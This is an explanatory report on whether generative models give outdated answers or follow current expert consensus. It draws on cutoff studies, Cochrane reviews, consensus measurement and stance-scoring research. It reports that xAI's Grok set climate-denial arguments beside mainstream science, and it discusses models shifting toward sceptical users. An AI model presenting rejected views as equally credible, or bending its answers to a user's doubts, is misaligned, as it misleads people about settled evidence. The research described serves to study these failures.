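# Whether generative models repeat outdated beliefs or follow current expert consensus

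## What an outdated answer from a model is

Generative models are programs that produce text or images after training on very large collections of mostly human-made material. Large language models write text, and image generators make pictures from written descriptions. The training material spans decades, during which specialists in medicine, palaeontology and many other fields changed their views considerably. A model has therefore often been trained on both an old view and its replacement. Researchers test which of the two it presents when asked, and how firmly.

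### Training and the knowledge cutoff

A language model starts as a network of numbers, called weights, with random values. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in real text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode much of the text's content as well as its grammar. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) describes the open training data of one model, OLMo 2, which contains about three trillion tokens. Of these, 2,479 billion come from a web crawl and 70 billion from a database of academic papers.

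Next-token prediction does not mark which sentences are outdated. The model learns to continue both an article that calls for more trials and a later article that reports their results. Developers then add a second stage, post-training, which turns the model into an assistant with a particular manner of answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

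The most common way to train an image generator is diffusion. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. Given pure noise and a new caption, the trained model produces an image similar to the training pictures that had similar captions. The method itself does not give more weight to a recent reconstruction of a dinosaur than to one from a 1960s children's book.

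After training ends, a model's weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it is April 30, 2026. The specifications of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* list a cutoff of January 2026, more than four months before the model's release on June 9.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model whose training text stops in 1913, and tests it and other historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events before the cutoff count as knowledge, while correct answers about later events count as leaks, meaning that newer text slipped into the training data. The leak test only works on a model that can recall the earlier events, since a model that recalls nothing will also show no leaks. A leak-free model with a 1913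 cutoff could hardly discuss penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928, but that would not be a fault in the model.

Ordinary cutoffs are less sharp, and a model's knowledge can be thin for a year or two before its declared cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered before the events happened. They graded each model's answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which the average dropped. xAI's Grok-4 did well until late 2024, which agrees with the November 2024 cutoff that xAI declares, but when the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that these drops reflect separate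 phases of training.

### Closed-book answers and retrieval

In a closed-book test, the model receives a question without any documents or a search tool, so its answer draws only on what its weights retain from training. With retrieval, the system first searches the web or a database and adds the texts it finds to the prompt. The model can then use those texts in its answer, though its weights stay the same.

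When the prompt includes the latest review, a correct answer shows mainly that the model can read it. Closed-book tests show which view prevailed in training, so they are of most interest here, even though many people now use models with search switched on.

Retrieval is the usual but incomplete remedy for a training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with search may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or the search may return only part of what matters. Vladika and colleagues add that a model sometimes rejects the retrieved text and answers from what it learned in training.

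### Antibiotics and repeat urinary infections

Urinary infections are common in children, and repeated ones can damage the kidneys. Some doctors therefore prescribe a low dose of antibiotics for months at a time to prevent the next infection. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews (studies that gather and appraise all the trials on one question), has examined whether this works. It published *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* in 2001 and updated it in 2006, 2011 and 2019.

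The 2001 version drew on three trials with 151 participants that compared antibiotics with a placebo or no treatment. Antibiotics seemed to cut the risk of another infection by almost two thirds. The reviewers did not trust this figure because most of the published studies had flaws known to exaggerate a treatment's effect, and they asked for large, properly randomised trials. The 2006 version drew on eight studies with 618 children, and the reviewers again asked for such trials. In their lay summary, Williams, Wei and colleagues (2006) explained that the infections antibiotics prevented had not made the children unwell, and so may not have needed preventing.

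The answer had changed by the 2011 version, which included twelve studies and 1,557 children. The pooled placebo comparisons still showed no clear effect, but the trials with a low risk of bias showed a drop of about a third in infections with symptoms (risk ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.95). The reviewers concluded that antibiotics appear to help, that the benefit is small, and that doctors must weigh it against bacterial resistance. The 2019 version, with sixteen studies and 2,036 children, kept that conclusion in slightly softer words: antibiotics "may" reduce the risk and the benefit "may be small". The conclusion still holds, and Lashkar and Nahata (2026), in *Antibiotic Stewardship in Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, cite the same review and would reserve preventive antibiotics for children at high risk, such as those with severe backflow of urine towards the kidneys.

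The example comes from Vladika and colleagues' dataset of changed Cochrane conclusions, which dates the "not enough information" verdict to 2011. But the sentence they quote for it is the last sentence of the 2006 abstract, and the 2011 abstract already reports a benefit, so the conclusion changed sometime between July 2006 and March 2011. The versions are easy to confuse because all four have the same title and the older abstracts are still online. A search tool could make the same mistake and give a model the 2006 conclusion as if it were the latest.

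Suppose a parent now asks a model whether long-term antibiotics would prevent another infection. A current answer would be that they may lower the risk, but the benefit is probably small, resistance is a concern, and doctors mostly reserve them for children at high risk. An outdated answer would be that nobody can say until there are results from larger and better trials. An invented answer might cite a trial of 9,000 children in which antibiotics prevented nine out of ten infections. No such trial exists, and all the studies in the 2019 review together enrolled fewer than a quarter as many children.

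The outdated answer, "there is too little evidence to say", is a claim about the state of medicine that a tester can check. It was a fair summary in 2006 but no longer is. Readers are more likely to overlook this answer than any other because it sounds modest. It is easy to mistake for abstention, where a model declines to answer or says "I don't know".

### What an outdated belief is, and four things it is not

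An outdated belief is a claim that experts once accepted and have since dropped or revised. It may be a definite answer to a question or, as with the antibiotics, the view that the question is open.

A stale fact differs from an outdated belief because it was true until the world changed. China was the most populous country until 2023, when India overtook it by United Nations estimates. A model with a 2022 cutoff will answer "China", and adding a date to the question, such as 2015, makes that answer correct. Adding a date doesn't make the claim about antibiotics correct, because the drugs worked as well in 2006 as they do now and only the evidence about them has changed. This difference affects where testers get the answer key (the set of answers that count as correct). They can look up when one country passed another, but deciding when specialists changed their minds takes judgement, and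 even a careful team can be wrong by five years.

Some cases involve both an outdated fact and an outdated expert judgement. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers calls for action. The model relied on higher American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. A legal limit is a fact that can change over time, like a population ranking, but it also rests on a medical judgement about how much lead is harmful, which can go out of date too. The thresholds also came from a different jurisdiction, so "outdated" only partly describes the error.

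A popular misconception is a belief that many people repeat but experts never held, such as the idea that humans use only ten percent of their brains. A model that makes this claim is repeating folklore, whereas a model that gives the 2006 answer on antibiotics is repeating medical literature that is now out of date. A poor score on a test that mixes the two kinds of question may not show which problem the model has.

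Retracted findings are a separate case. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and in 2010 the journal retracted it. Most specialists had never accepted the link, so the retraction did not reverse a consensus. The 2006 Cochrane review, by contrast, contained nothing to retract, but a newer version replaced it. Most outdated beliefs are probably also replaced without a retraction, so a test built from retraction notices would miss them, and removing every retracted paper from the training data would leave them in.

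Hallucination is the hardest to separate, partly because people use the word loosely. *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) defines it as output that is factually incorrect or nonsensical. Read literally, that definition covers every outdated answer, though the paper lists out-of-date content as a separate problem. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which the model produces something with no basis in the record at all, like the trial of 9,000 children.

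*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outdated answers from invented ones for facts about who holds an office or owns a company. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 gave a name that appears nowhere in the paper's record of the club's coaches. When asked about Paris Saint-Germain, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had coached the club some years earlier. Both wrong answers read fluently, but a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations separated former holders from invented ones with scores between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

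Outdated answers and hallucinations are harder to tell apart from the outside, and the usual tools for catching hallucinations work badly on outdated answers. One tool measures entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one continuation. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers naming former holders and 2.93 for invented answers. Screening for high entropy missed 55 percent of the answers naming former holders. Another tool asks the same question several times and looks for disagreement, but a model that has stored an old answer tends to give it every time. Elbadry and colleagues studied six small models and excluded shifts in scientific consensus, so applying their results to outdated beliefs is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since in both cases the model is reproducing something its training data contained.

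### Two reasons for an old answer

An answer can be out of date because a fact changed after the model's training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues give the example of Llama-2, which has a September 2022 cutoff and named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Josh Shapiro had taken over in January 2023, so the training data could not have included the change.

A model may also give the old view even though the change was in its training data. The same model said Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, but Sharp owned it by then, two years before the cutoff. Both reasons can apply at once, as with Tuchel. He had left Paris Saint-Germain before the cutoff, so the model's answer was wrong even for September 2022, and the club changed coach again after the cutoff.

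When a model misses a change that came after its training cutoff, the error shows little except when training stopped. A closed-book model, however well built, can get such a question right only by a lucky guess, though a newer version or a search tool may correct the error. The lead example is an error of this kind, since Pęzik and colleagues place Llama 3.1's cutoff in October 2023, four months before the European limit changed.

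When the change happened well within the period the training data covers, an outdated answer is much more informative. The training data included both views, and something in the training or the wording of the question favoured the one experts had abandoned. A newer version of the model will not necessarily fix this. These are also the cases that raise questions about a model's honesty and its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often its claims are right.

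The antibiotics question is one of these informative cases. Vladika and colleagues date the cutoffs of all eight models they tested to 2023, and Cochrane's answer had changed by March 2011. That twelve-year gap is too long for an imprecise cutoff to explain an outdated answer. It does not quite prove that a particular model was trained on the newer reviews, because most developers publish little about their data. OLMo 2's training data is searchable, however, and Vladika and colleagues found both old and new versions of the Cochrane reviews in it.

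## What expert consensus is and when it has shifted

The antibiotics example used Cochrane's reviews as a proxy for what doctors believed. Each review gives the conclusion of a small team, not the results of a poll of kidney specialists. The proxy is probably harmless there, but in other cases it can badly misrepresent expert opinion.

Expert consensus is the view that most qualified specialists in a field hold on a question at a stated date. A consensus shift is a change in that view, either from one answer to another or between an answer and "not known". Anyone who applies the definition has to decide who counts as a specialist, how many must agree, what exactly they agree on, and when.

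### Who agrees, on what and when

Computer scientists have an unusually good record of their own opinions on whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers on this question three times. The share who thought the two classes differ rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. The size of the majority also depends on who is counted, since the share was 99 percent among only the experts in the 2019 poll.

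No particular percentage separates a majority from a consensus. A field that splits 55 to 45 is better described as divided, even though 55 percent counts as "most", and a model that reports the division is more accurate. A headcount also doesn't measure how firmly people hold their views. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams once put the chance that P equals NP at 20 percent. Lance Fortnow replied in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch, that this was nearly 20 points too high. A poll that asked only which answer was likelier would have recorded the same response from both.

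The wording of the claim matters just as much. The infections in Cochrane's 2006 review had caused no illness, so "do antibiotics prevent infections?" and "do antibiotics prevent illness?" had different answers, although a parent might mean the same thing by either question.

Specialists mostly change their minds over years, so a shift in consensus is hard to date exactly. Individual doctors presumably changed their minds about antibiotics both before and after Cochrane did. It is fairly safe to state the accepted view for 2001 or 2019, but much less safe for 2008.

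### What researchers use in place of a headcount

On most questions nobody has polled the specialists, so researchers use a stand-in that is easier to find.

In medicine, the usual measure of expert consensus is a systematic review. Its advantage is that the reviewers state how they searched for trials and how they judged each one. But a review grades the evidence, and specialists may believe something for other reasons. A 2011 Cochrane review of flossing found no trials that measured whether it prevents tooth decay, and dentists continued to recommend it. A model's answer could be "dentists recommend it" or "trials have not shown that it prevents decay", and either would be correct, because the first is about what dentists advise and the second is about the trial evidence.

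Clinical guidelines come closer to what doctors do, since a panel of specialists usually writes them. The panel also weighs costs, local conditions and how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit, so guidelines can differ even where the evidence is the same. An American panel has recommended since 2024 that women start breast screening at 40, while the British health service sends its first invitations at around 50, though neither country's specialists hold an outdated belief about what mammograms detect.

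Where surveys exist, they are the best stand-in for expert consensus because they measure opinion directly. But they rarely cover the narrow questions needed to test a model. The respondents may not be typical of experts in the field, and Gasarch's first poll had only 100 of them. Survey results also go out of date.

Counting papers takes the least effort of any method and covers the most research. Its main weakness is that scientists seldom restate what they all accept. In a 2013 study, John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers and found that about two thirds took no position on whether humans are warming the planet. Of those that did, 97 percent agreed that humans are. Most of the others probably took no position because the point was no longer worth making, though the omission could also suggest indifference or doubt. A count also gives the same weight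 to a paper that everyone in the field relies on and one that nobody has read.

### Counting opinions on superconductivity

Language models have made it possible to count many more papers, and to count them by what they argue. Cheng, He and colleagues tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026) on high-temperature superconductivity, which physicists have disagreed about for decades.

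A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature because its electrons form pairs. In the classic theory of 1957, vibrations of the material's atoms bind the pairs. That theory works well for many simple metals but cannot explain the cuprates, a family of copper compounds discovered in the late 1980s that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Physicists have since proposed many other mechanisms, several of which involve magnetism.

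The researchers collected 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 in total. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"), guided by 25 expert-labelled examples, including some unrelated to any mechanism to show the model when to give zeros. The researchers also recorded which materials each paper studied and what kinds of evidence it used. They found that 5,446 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average.

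The scale has no negative scores, so a paper that argues against a mechanism can score no lower than one that never mentions it. The totals therefore measure support but not opposition. This matters a lot in a field where much of the work is ruling things out.

To see whether the scores were stable, Cheng and colleagues drew 50 papers at random from the full collection, including papers that should score zero throughout. They reworded the instructions and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the model's output and tried other models. The ranking of the mechanisms barely changed. Changing the model made the largest difference, and all five models tested were OpenAI's, so models from other developers might well disagree more. Stable scores can also be wrong, because a model that misreads a certain kind of abstract may misread it every time. The evidence for accuracy is less rigorous. The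 patterns broadly match what physicists already know about their field. For example, the model linked magnetic mechanisms to experiments that scatter neutrons off a material, which is how physicists usually look for those mechanisms.

The results differed sharply between families of materials. Cuprates dominate the literature, so a single total for all superconductors would mostly reflect opinion about cuprates. "What causes superconductivity?" is too broad to have one consensus answer, so a fair test would have to name the material.

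Opinion also shifted over time, often after a discovery. Atomic vibrations were the leading explanation until the discovery of the cuprates, when support spread across several rivals, many of which physicists still dispute. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s revived some support for vibrations, and the discovery of iron-based superconductors later that decade added some for magnetic explanations. Interest in the spin liquid, a well-known proposal, has declined in recent decades. The study traces a change from broad agreement to "not known", which is a consensus shift even though no new explanation is generally accepted.

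Cheng and colleagues then weighted the papers, a step that looks less reliable. They multiplied each paper's score by its number of citations and by a factor that shrinks with the age of the techniques it used. A technique introduced ten years ago gets a weight of about 0.61, and one introduced forty years ago about 0.14. After this step, support for the vibration theory fell even for superconductors that are pure elements. The researchers suggest that the weighting brings out emerging reinterpretations. But elements such as lead and tin are textbook examples of the vibration theory, and specialists seem unlikely to have abandoned it for them. A simpler explanation is that the formula favours newer techniques and much-cited papers, and few such papers are about elements like lead.

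The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, including that their method cannot tell supportive citations from critical ones, that citations do not establish truth, and that even they find it hard to agree fully on how to read the literature. Their study is best read as a record of what influential papers have supported. It is good evidence that opinion changed and roughly when, but weaker evidence of what most physicists in the field believed in any given year.

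### What specialists know that papers leave out

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that knowing what not to read is an important skill for scientists. Over years of talking to each other, specialists learn whose measurements are careful and which ideas the field has stopped taking seriously, so they can dismiss a fringe paper without much thought. Little of this knowledge is published, since few scientists bother to refute work that their colleagues already ignore, and any method that relies on published text will therefore mostly miss it.

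A fringe paper can look like ordinary research. Collins and colleagues point to viXra, an online archive for alternative views whose contributors are often qualified scientists writing in the standard style. Several of its papers derive the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, from the golden ratio or from the packing of spheres. Physicists regard these matches as coincidences and accept that nobody yet knows whether a deeper law explains the number. Someone who counted papers on this narrow question could find many confident derivations and few papers where physicists say they don't know.

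The argument is persuasive about such parts of a subject, but it applies less well elsewhere, because publications do show something of which work scientists trust. Scientists cite the work they rely on and leave out the rest, so Cheng and colleagues probably removed most of the fringe by keeping only the most-cited papers. Reviews and textbooks record similar judgements. Collins and colleagues themselves accept that models mostly give mainstream answers on technical subjects, because mainstream material dominates what is online. This published evidence is least useful when opinion has just changed, because citations take years to build up and specialists may have dropped an idea well before the literature makes that obvious.

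### When an official body departs from the specialists

A health agency's position can be an unreliable guide to expert consensus, even though such agencies employ specialists and publish plain, dated statements. Until November 2025, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States, stated that vaccines do not cause autism. On November 19, the agency rewrote the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link with the vaccines infants receive. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

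Medical societies objected at once. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, and had found no link.

The two sides were partly talking about different claims. The doctors said that large studies had looked for a link and found none, while the agency said that studies had not excluded every possibility, which would be true of almost any suspected harm from almost any medicine. The agency did have a narrower point about particular vaccines. The best-known research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and an older expert review had found too little evidence to judge the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. That might be a reason to call the narrower question open, but it does not show that specialists had changed their minds about vaccines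 and autism, and the societies' response suggests that they had not.

In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of diseases covered by its childhood schedule, the list of vaccines it recommends for every child, from 17 to 11. It stopped recommending vaccines against influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis A, among others, for all children. The government said that other wealthy countries, Denmark in particular, recommend fewer vaccines, and that a shorter list would help restore public trust. The Academy replied that Denmark has different disease risks and a different health system, and published its own schedule, which kept the routine recommendations.

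The Academy and other medical groups had already sued the government over its vaccine policy. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, put the new schedule on hold because the government had bypassed its expert committee on vaccines. He also found that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had probably acted unlawfully in the way he replaced the committee's members earlier. The order was preliminary and did not decide which schedule is better for children.

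Neither change was a consensus shift by the definition above. An official statement is evidence of what specialists think only as long as specialists shape it. If the CDC's page were the measure, "vaccines do not cause autism" would have been the accepted view on November 18 and an outdated belief the next day, though no new study had appeared and paediatricians had not changed their minds. The schedule differs slightly because a recommendation is a policy as well as a belief. A doctor can think that the rotavirus vaccine works and still doubt that every child needs it, so even a schedule that specialists had written freely would be an imperfect record of what they believe about the vaccines.

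### When a proof overturns an expectation

A proof settles a mathematical question whatever anyone thinks, but mathematicians also hold opinions about unsettled questions. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved two of the best-known of these opinions wrong.

In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that exponential growth is unavoidable and that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, holds that as the conditions involve more variables, the number of steps needed by the best possible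 method gets ever closer to 2^n.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent in the new method's running time as roughly n · log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic released its own proof, and other researchers soon posted simpler ones.

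Whether this overturned a consensus depends on which hypothesis is meant and who is asked. In January 2012, a speaker who had worked on both hypotheses with Paturi gave a survey talk, the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*. There was "no consensus on whether these hypotheses are true or false", according to its abstract. About two years later, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams told an audience that SETH was probably false and called this "the minority opinion", which suggests that most colleagues leaned the other way. Williams has now been proved right. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

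Researchers still relied heavily on the hypotheses. Hundreds of papers have the form "if ETH is true, then this other problem is hard too". These papers remain correct even if ETH is false, because their results are conditional. Their conclusions may also hold, since Computational Complexity points out that the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. But a program that counted papers could easily misclassify this use as belief, and the error would persist for years because the old papers would still outnumber the new ones.

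The other expectation was about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n grids takes about n^3 multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It could never go below 2, because the answer alone contains n^2 numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better. For grids with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means ten times as many multiplications as an exponent of 2, ignoring constant factors.

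Many researchers expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues expressed "extreme confidence" in it over the decades, and that he doubted them because there was no strong argument either way. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had reported much the same, saying that opinions depended on "a sense of how the world should be". The best known exponent had fallen for half a century and 2 would have been a tidy place for it to stop, but nobody had shown that it couldn't stop at a higher value.

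Whether a widely shared conjecture counts as a consensus belief depends on the exact claim. As late as the summer of 2026, specialists agreed that the exponent was unknown, that it was somewhere between 2 and about 2.37, and that many people expected it to be 2. They did not agree that it was 2, and would not have stated that as fact in a textbook. A model that flatly answered "2" in 2024 was therefore wrong by the standards of that year too. The outdated belief is the whole cautious statement, and the consensus has shifted from "not known" to 9/4.

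ETH fits the same pattern, but P versus NP is harder to classify. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, yet nearly all the experts in Gasarch's last poll believed that they do. In 2018, Fortnow compared this view to believing that the earth is round. By the definition, there is a consensus that P and NP are different, but not that they are known to be different. A careful answer from a model would therefore describe the difference as widely believed by experts but unproven.

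## How a model's stance is read from what it says

The answer "most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it" makes a claim and shows how firmly to take it. An answer's epistemic stance is the kind of commitment it expresses to a claim. It can assert the claim, hedge it, attribute it to someone, deny it or decline to judge. Two models can favour the same view but leave readers with different impressions, so a test of outdated beliefs has to record the stance as well as the claim.

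### Five answers about antibiotics

Suppose a parent asks whether long-term antibiotics would lower a child's risk of another urinary infection. A model could take any of these stances:

- Asserting: "Yes, a low daily dose lowers the risk."
- Hedging: "They may lower the risk, but the benefit is probably small."
- Attributing: "Cochrane's reviewers concluded in 2019 that they may lower the risk."
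- Denying: "No, they make no difference to the risk."
- Declining: "I can't judge that. Please ask your child's doctor."

The hedged answer comes closest to the current view because the evidence is modest. A tester who rewarded firmness would prefer the first answer, which overstates what the trials found. The attributed answer is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model would make the same claim in its own voice. "Cochrane's reviewers asked for better trials in 2006" is just as accurate but would leave the parent with the old view.

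The stance also depends on which claim the tester has in mind. The outdated answer, "there is too little evidence to say", is neutral about the drugs but is itself a claim about the research.

### Naming the current view and still misleading

A model might tell the parent that some reviewers think antibiotics help while others find the evidence too thin. The first view is the current conclusion of the Cochrane review and the second comes from an earlier version of it, so the answer presents a revised conclusion as an ongoing disagreement. This is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported finding and a rejected one as about equally credible.

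One widely used chatbot has shown false balance on climate change. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the third version of xAI's Grok set fringe arguments beside mainstream climate science. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler recognised many of the fringe arguments as old talking points that were not worth raising again. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. That explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence.

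A model can mistakenly treat a settled question as open, or an open question as settled. An example of the second mistake is answering "2" without qualification when asked for the matrix multiplication exponent in 2024. A test that only checks whether the expected view appears somewhere in the answer would miss both mistakes.

### Ways of measuring stance

In a forced-choice test, the model picks from fixed options, such as "yes", "no" and "not enough evidence". Scoring is quick and needs no interpretation, which is partly why tests that set old medical guidelines against new ones often use multiple choice. The test shows which option the model favours, but not how firmly the model would have stated that claim in its own words. A model that picks "yes" might otherwise have written that the benefit is small or that the parent should see a doctor.

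Free answers keep the hedges and attributions, but someone has to read and classify them. Large studies usually give this work to another language model, called a judge, with written instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to sort the answers of six AI systems into three classes: the answer takes a position, refuses, or "asserts a default", meaning that it presents a position as the neutral or mainstream answer. The judges chose the same class for 93.9 percent of all answers but only 88.6 percent of those about climate change. Their disagreements about climate answers were often over whether stating the consensus as fact counts as taking a position or asserting a default. Answers to questions with a strong expert consensus are therefore among the harder ones to classify.

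A judge can also misread an answer when it lacks context. Timoneda's judges scored each answer without the surrounding conversation. When a scripted user demanded a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied with a bare "Yes". On a scale where 10 is full condemnation, one judge often scored this as 5 and the other as 0, the score for defending Nazism. The average for Google's Gemma at that point in the conversation was 5.26. Timoneda then rescored the short answers in context, and the average rose to 10.

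Numerical scales like this one show small differences, but they combine what a model claims and how firmly it claims it into a single number. They also need the right answer to be at one end. That works for vaccine safety, where the unambiguous answer is the consensus, but on a scale for the antibiotics question from "useless" to "certainly works", an overstatement would get the highest score.

Models that behave very differently can have the same average score on a scale. Timoneda gives the example of three systems that all average 5 out of 10 on abortion. One refuses every question, and the scorer counts each refusal as 5. Another gives every user the same balanced answer. The third gives pro-choice answers to liberal users and pro-life answers to conservative ones, so it may never give any user an answer that scores 5.

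Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times, reveals variation that cannot be seen in a single answer. Consistency is not evidence that an answer is current, because a model can give the same outdated answer every time. Repeating the same wording also does not show how the model would respond to a different wording.

### Stance as a set of probabilities

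If a model's stance can vary from one answer to the next, it makes sense to define it by how often each kind of response occurs. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, do this for online communities. They begin with a fixed list of responses, R, which includes disputing a claim, suspending judgement, demanding evidence, looking for another cause and deferring to an authority. For a community c, the stance is a function

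Ψ_c : E × U → Δ(R)

Here E is the set of possible events, U is the set of uncertain contexts where they come up, and Δ(R) is the set of probability distributions over the responses. For an event e in a context u, the function Ψ_c gives each kind of response a probability. Any actual response r is a random draw from that distribution, written r ~ Ψ_c(e, u).

The same definition applies to a single model if the list consists of the five stances used here. A model asked about antibiotics in neutral words might hedge with probability 0.7, assert with probability 0.2 and decline with probability 0.1. Its stance is this whole probability distribution, and each answer is a sample from it. If the parent says they have read that the drugs are useless, u changes, and the probabilities may change too.

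Gerard and colleagues measured consistency by generating five answers to each prompt and calculating the entropy of their stances, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of answers with stance k. Five answers with the same stance give 0 bits, a four-to-one split gives 0.72, and five different stances give 2.32.

The researchers used prompts or further training to make models write like particular communities, such as Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of certain events and asked about those events in vague terms. The models still responded much as their communities had, with entropy below 0.7 bits, compared with more than 1.2 for the controls. A model can apparently keep a community's way of responding to uncertainty after losing the facts that went with it, so a confident or doubtful tone is a poor guide to what the model has stored. But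 all the communities were political or military, and the researchers have not yet tested scientific ones.

### How three small models responded to sceptics

People often include an opinion in their questions, and models are known to tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. A sceptical user would therefore be expected to push a model towards false balance. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collecting 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

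Some prompts asked about an accepted fact, such as whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief, which the model was supposed to correct. Cheon kept each question fixed and varied the user's remarks, which were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned remarks were a control to test whether the models reacted to any opinion or only to doubt.

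A judge scored the responses from 0 to 3, but the scores barely changed because nearly all were already close to the maximum. Cheon therefore counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that present two equal sides. No model shifted towards false balance. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's rose by only 0.002. Remarks expressing concern had almost no effect on any of the models.

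A phrase count measures wording, and a model can write "scientists overwhelmingly agree" more often without changing its position. As a check, Cheon showed a judge pairs of Llama's answers to the same question, one written for a neutral user and one for a strong sceptic. The judge picked the answer written for the sceptic as the more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Llama's stance does seem to shift, though less than one might infer from the tripled phrase count.

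Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were perfectly accurate for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72 percent accurate for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Qwen registered the user's doubt and kept its position, while Mistral stayed steady mainly because it barely registered the doubt. The two models would seem equally robust from their answers alone, but Mistral's steadiness might not last in other conditions. Mistral did start to react over five turns of mounting pressure about climate change, asserting the consensus more strongly.

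There is less evidence for this explanation than for the behaviour it is meant to explain. A score of 72 percent is still better than guessing, so Mistral's activations contain some information about the user's doubt, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Cheon tested whether Llama uses this information by replacing its activations for a sceptical prompt with those for a neutral one. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

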